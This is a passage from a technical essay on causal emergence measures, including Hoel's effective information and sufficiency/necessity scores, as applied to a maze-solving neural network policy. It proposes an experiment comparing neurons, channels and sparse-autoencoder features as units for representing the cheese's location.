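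In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) defends equal weights at each level, arguing that if the weights had to come from the finest level, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. This is a reasonable point about measuring one level, but comparing two levels then changes both the description and the weights.

Hoel's revised theory relies less on this choice. It uses a cause's sufficiency, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity, which is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause does not occur. An entropy-based version replaces sufficiency with determinism and necessity with specificity (how distinct the effects of different causes are). In both versions, the measure is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. The table applies the measures to the four-state example.

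| Measure | Four states | Two groups, equal weights | Two groups, weights ¾ and ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective information | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Determinism + specificity − 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency + necessity − 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Both new measures still show a gain when the weights stay fixed. For determinism and specificity, this gain comes only from dividing the same 0.81 bits by a smaller maximum, 1 bit instead of 2. The gain in the last row is more meaningful because state 1 is not necessary for its effect, which states 2 and 3 also have, while the group of all three is necessary. So the revision answers the objection about weights, but it still gives higher scores to grouping activations by the move they produce.

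Hoel now measures the gain at each step from the finest description to the coarsest and credits each level with its own contribution, rather than searching for a single best level. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to a system's full multiscale structure and distinguishes systems whose causal workings are concentrated at coarse levels from those where fine levels dominate. Such an analysis of a policy might show that both the channels and coarser variables built from them contribute.

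### Neurons, features and the same four states

Replacing neurons with features usually doesn't merge states, so it isn't a coarser description in Hoel's sense. In the two-neuron network, the four states that occur remain distinct after the change of coordinates, and their effective information about the move is 1 bit in either description. If one forces every combination of the neurons' values, including the five that never occur, the effective information is 0.67 bits for the neurons and still 1 bit for the features. That difference isn't evidence about how the network works on real inputs.

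Single units are easier to compare. Forcing one unit and setting the other at random gives an EI of 1 bit for feature *c*, 0 bits for feature *w* and 0.23 bits for each neuron. IIA gives the same ranking. But EI doesn't measure the direction of an effect, so a feature that always sent the agent away from the cheese would also have an EI of 1 bit.

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, computed EI for small trained classifiers. They divided each neuron's activation range into bins, fed random values into a layer and measured how much information reached the next one. EI changed most when the training error fell fastest, though its values depended on the number of bins. Even with images of handwritten digits shrunk to 5×5 pixels and hidden layers of six neurons, they ran ten million random samples for each measurement.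 A full calculation is infeasible for the maze network, where one layer has 32,768 neurons.

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, come closer to the question about policies. They trained agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and measured causal emergence in a layer of 64 neurons. Its level early in training predicted the final reward better than standard measures of the activations did. However, they used a different measure, which estimates how much the whole layer reveals about its future beyond what its parts reveal. They computed it from recorded activity without intervening, and Hoel objects to such measures because they depend on which states the system visits. Pigozzi and Levin also used only one set of parts, the neurons, and did not look for a goal.

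### An experiment at several grains

No published study appears to have computed effective information or goal-directedness for the same trained policy at the levels of neurons, channels and features. The maze network would be a good place to start, because researchers have already identified eleven channels that track the cheese and have a behavioural account of when the agent pursues it.

One would train several sparse autoencoders on the layer that contains those channels, using the 128 activations at each position as one input. Several are needed because autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. Each feature would have a 16×16 map, as a channel does, so the two could be compared. To swap a feature, one would add only the resulting change in the reconstruction, as Perales Valdes and Garg did. For single neurons, one would swap only those at the old and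 new cheese positions. Random directions would provide a baseline, and a rotation trained to target the cheese would show how well linear directions can do when optimized for it.

The next step is to measure IIA for one map, two maps, four and so on. The maps should be chosen by their effects in one set of mazes and tested in another. The test set should include larger mazes and cheese positions that the first set lacks, because a mapping that only fits the selected examples would fail there. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score the method can produce by itself. Deleting the chosen maps should reduce the agent's pursuit of cheese without making it bump into walls or stop going to the corner.

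If three feature maps did as well as the eleven channels on new mazes, and this held for most dictionaries, features would be the better grain for describing how this network represents the cheese's location. If it took as many features as channels, the autoencoder would have added little. A trained rotation that beat both would suggest that the network represents the location along directions that neither the channels nor the dictionaries capture well. If all the methods needed most of the layer, the representation would be too spread out for a short list of any kind of unit to capture.

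One could then compute EI and MEG for the same maps with little extra work. For EI, one would write a cheese signal at each free square in turn and record the move, weighting the squares first equally and then by how often the cheese appeared there in training. For MEG, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, every unit should have the same number of possible values. A unit with high EI but low IIA would influence the moves without carrying the target in the way the algorithm requires. A channel for the next action could well have this profile.

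Using a convolutional network may give channels an advantage, since each channel is already laid out like the maze. Repeating the experiment on a policy with only fully connected layers would show how much of the result depends on this layout.
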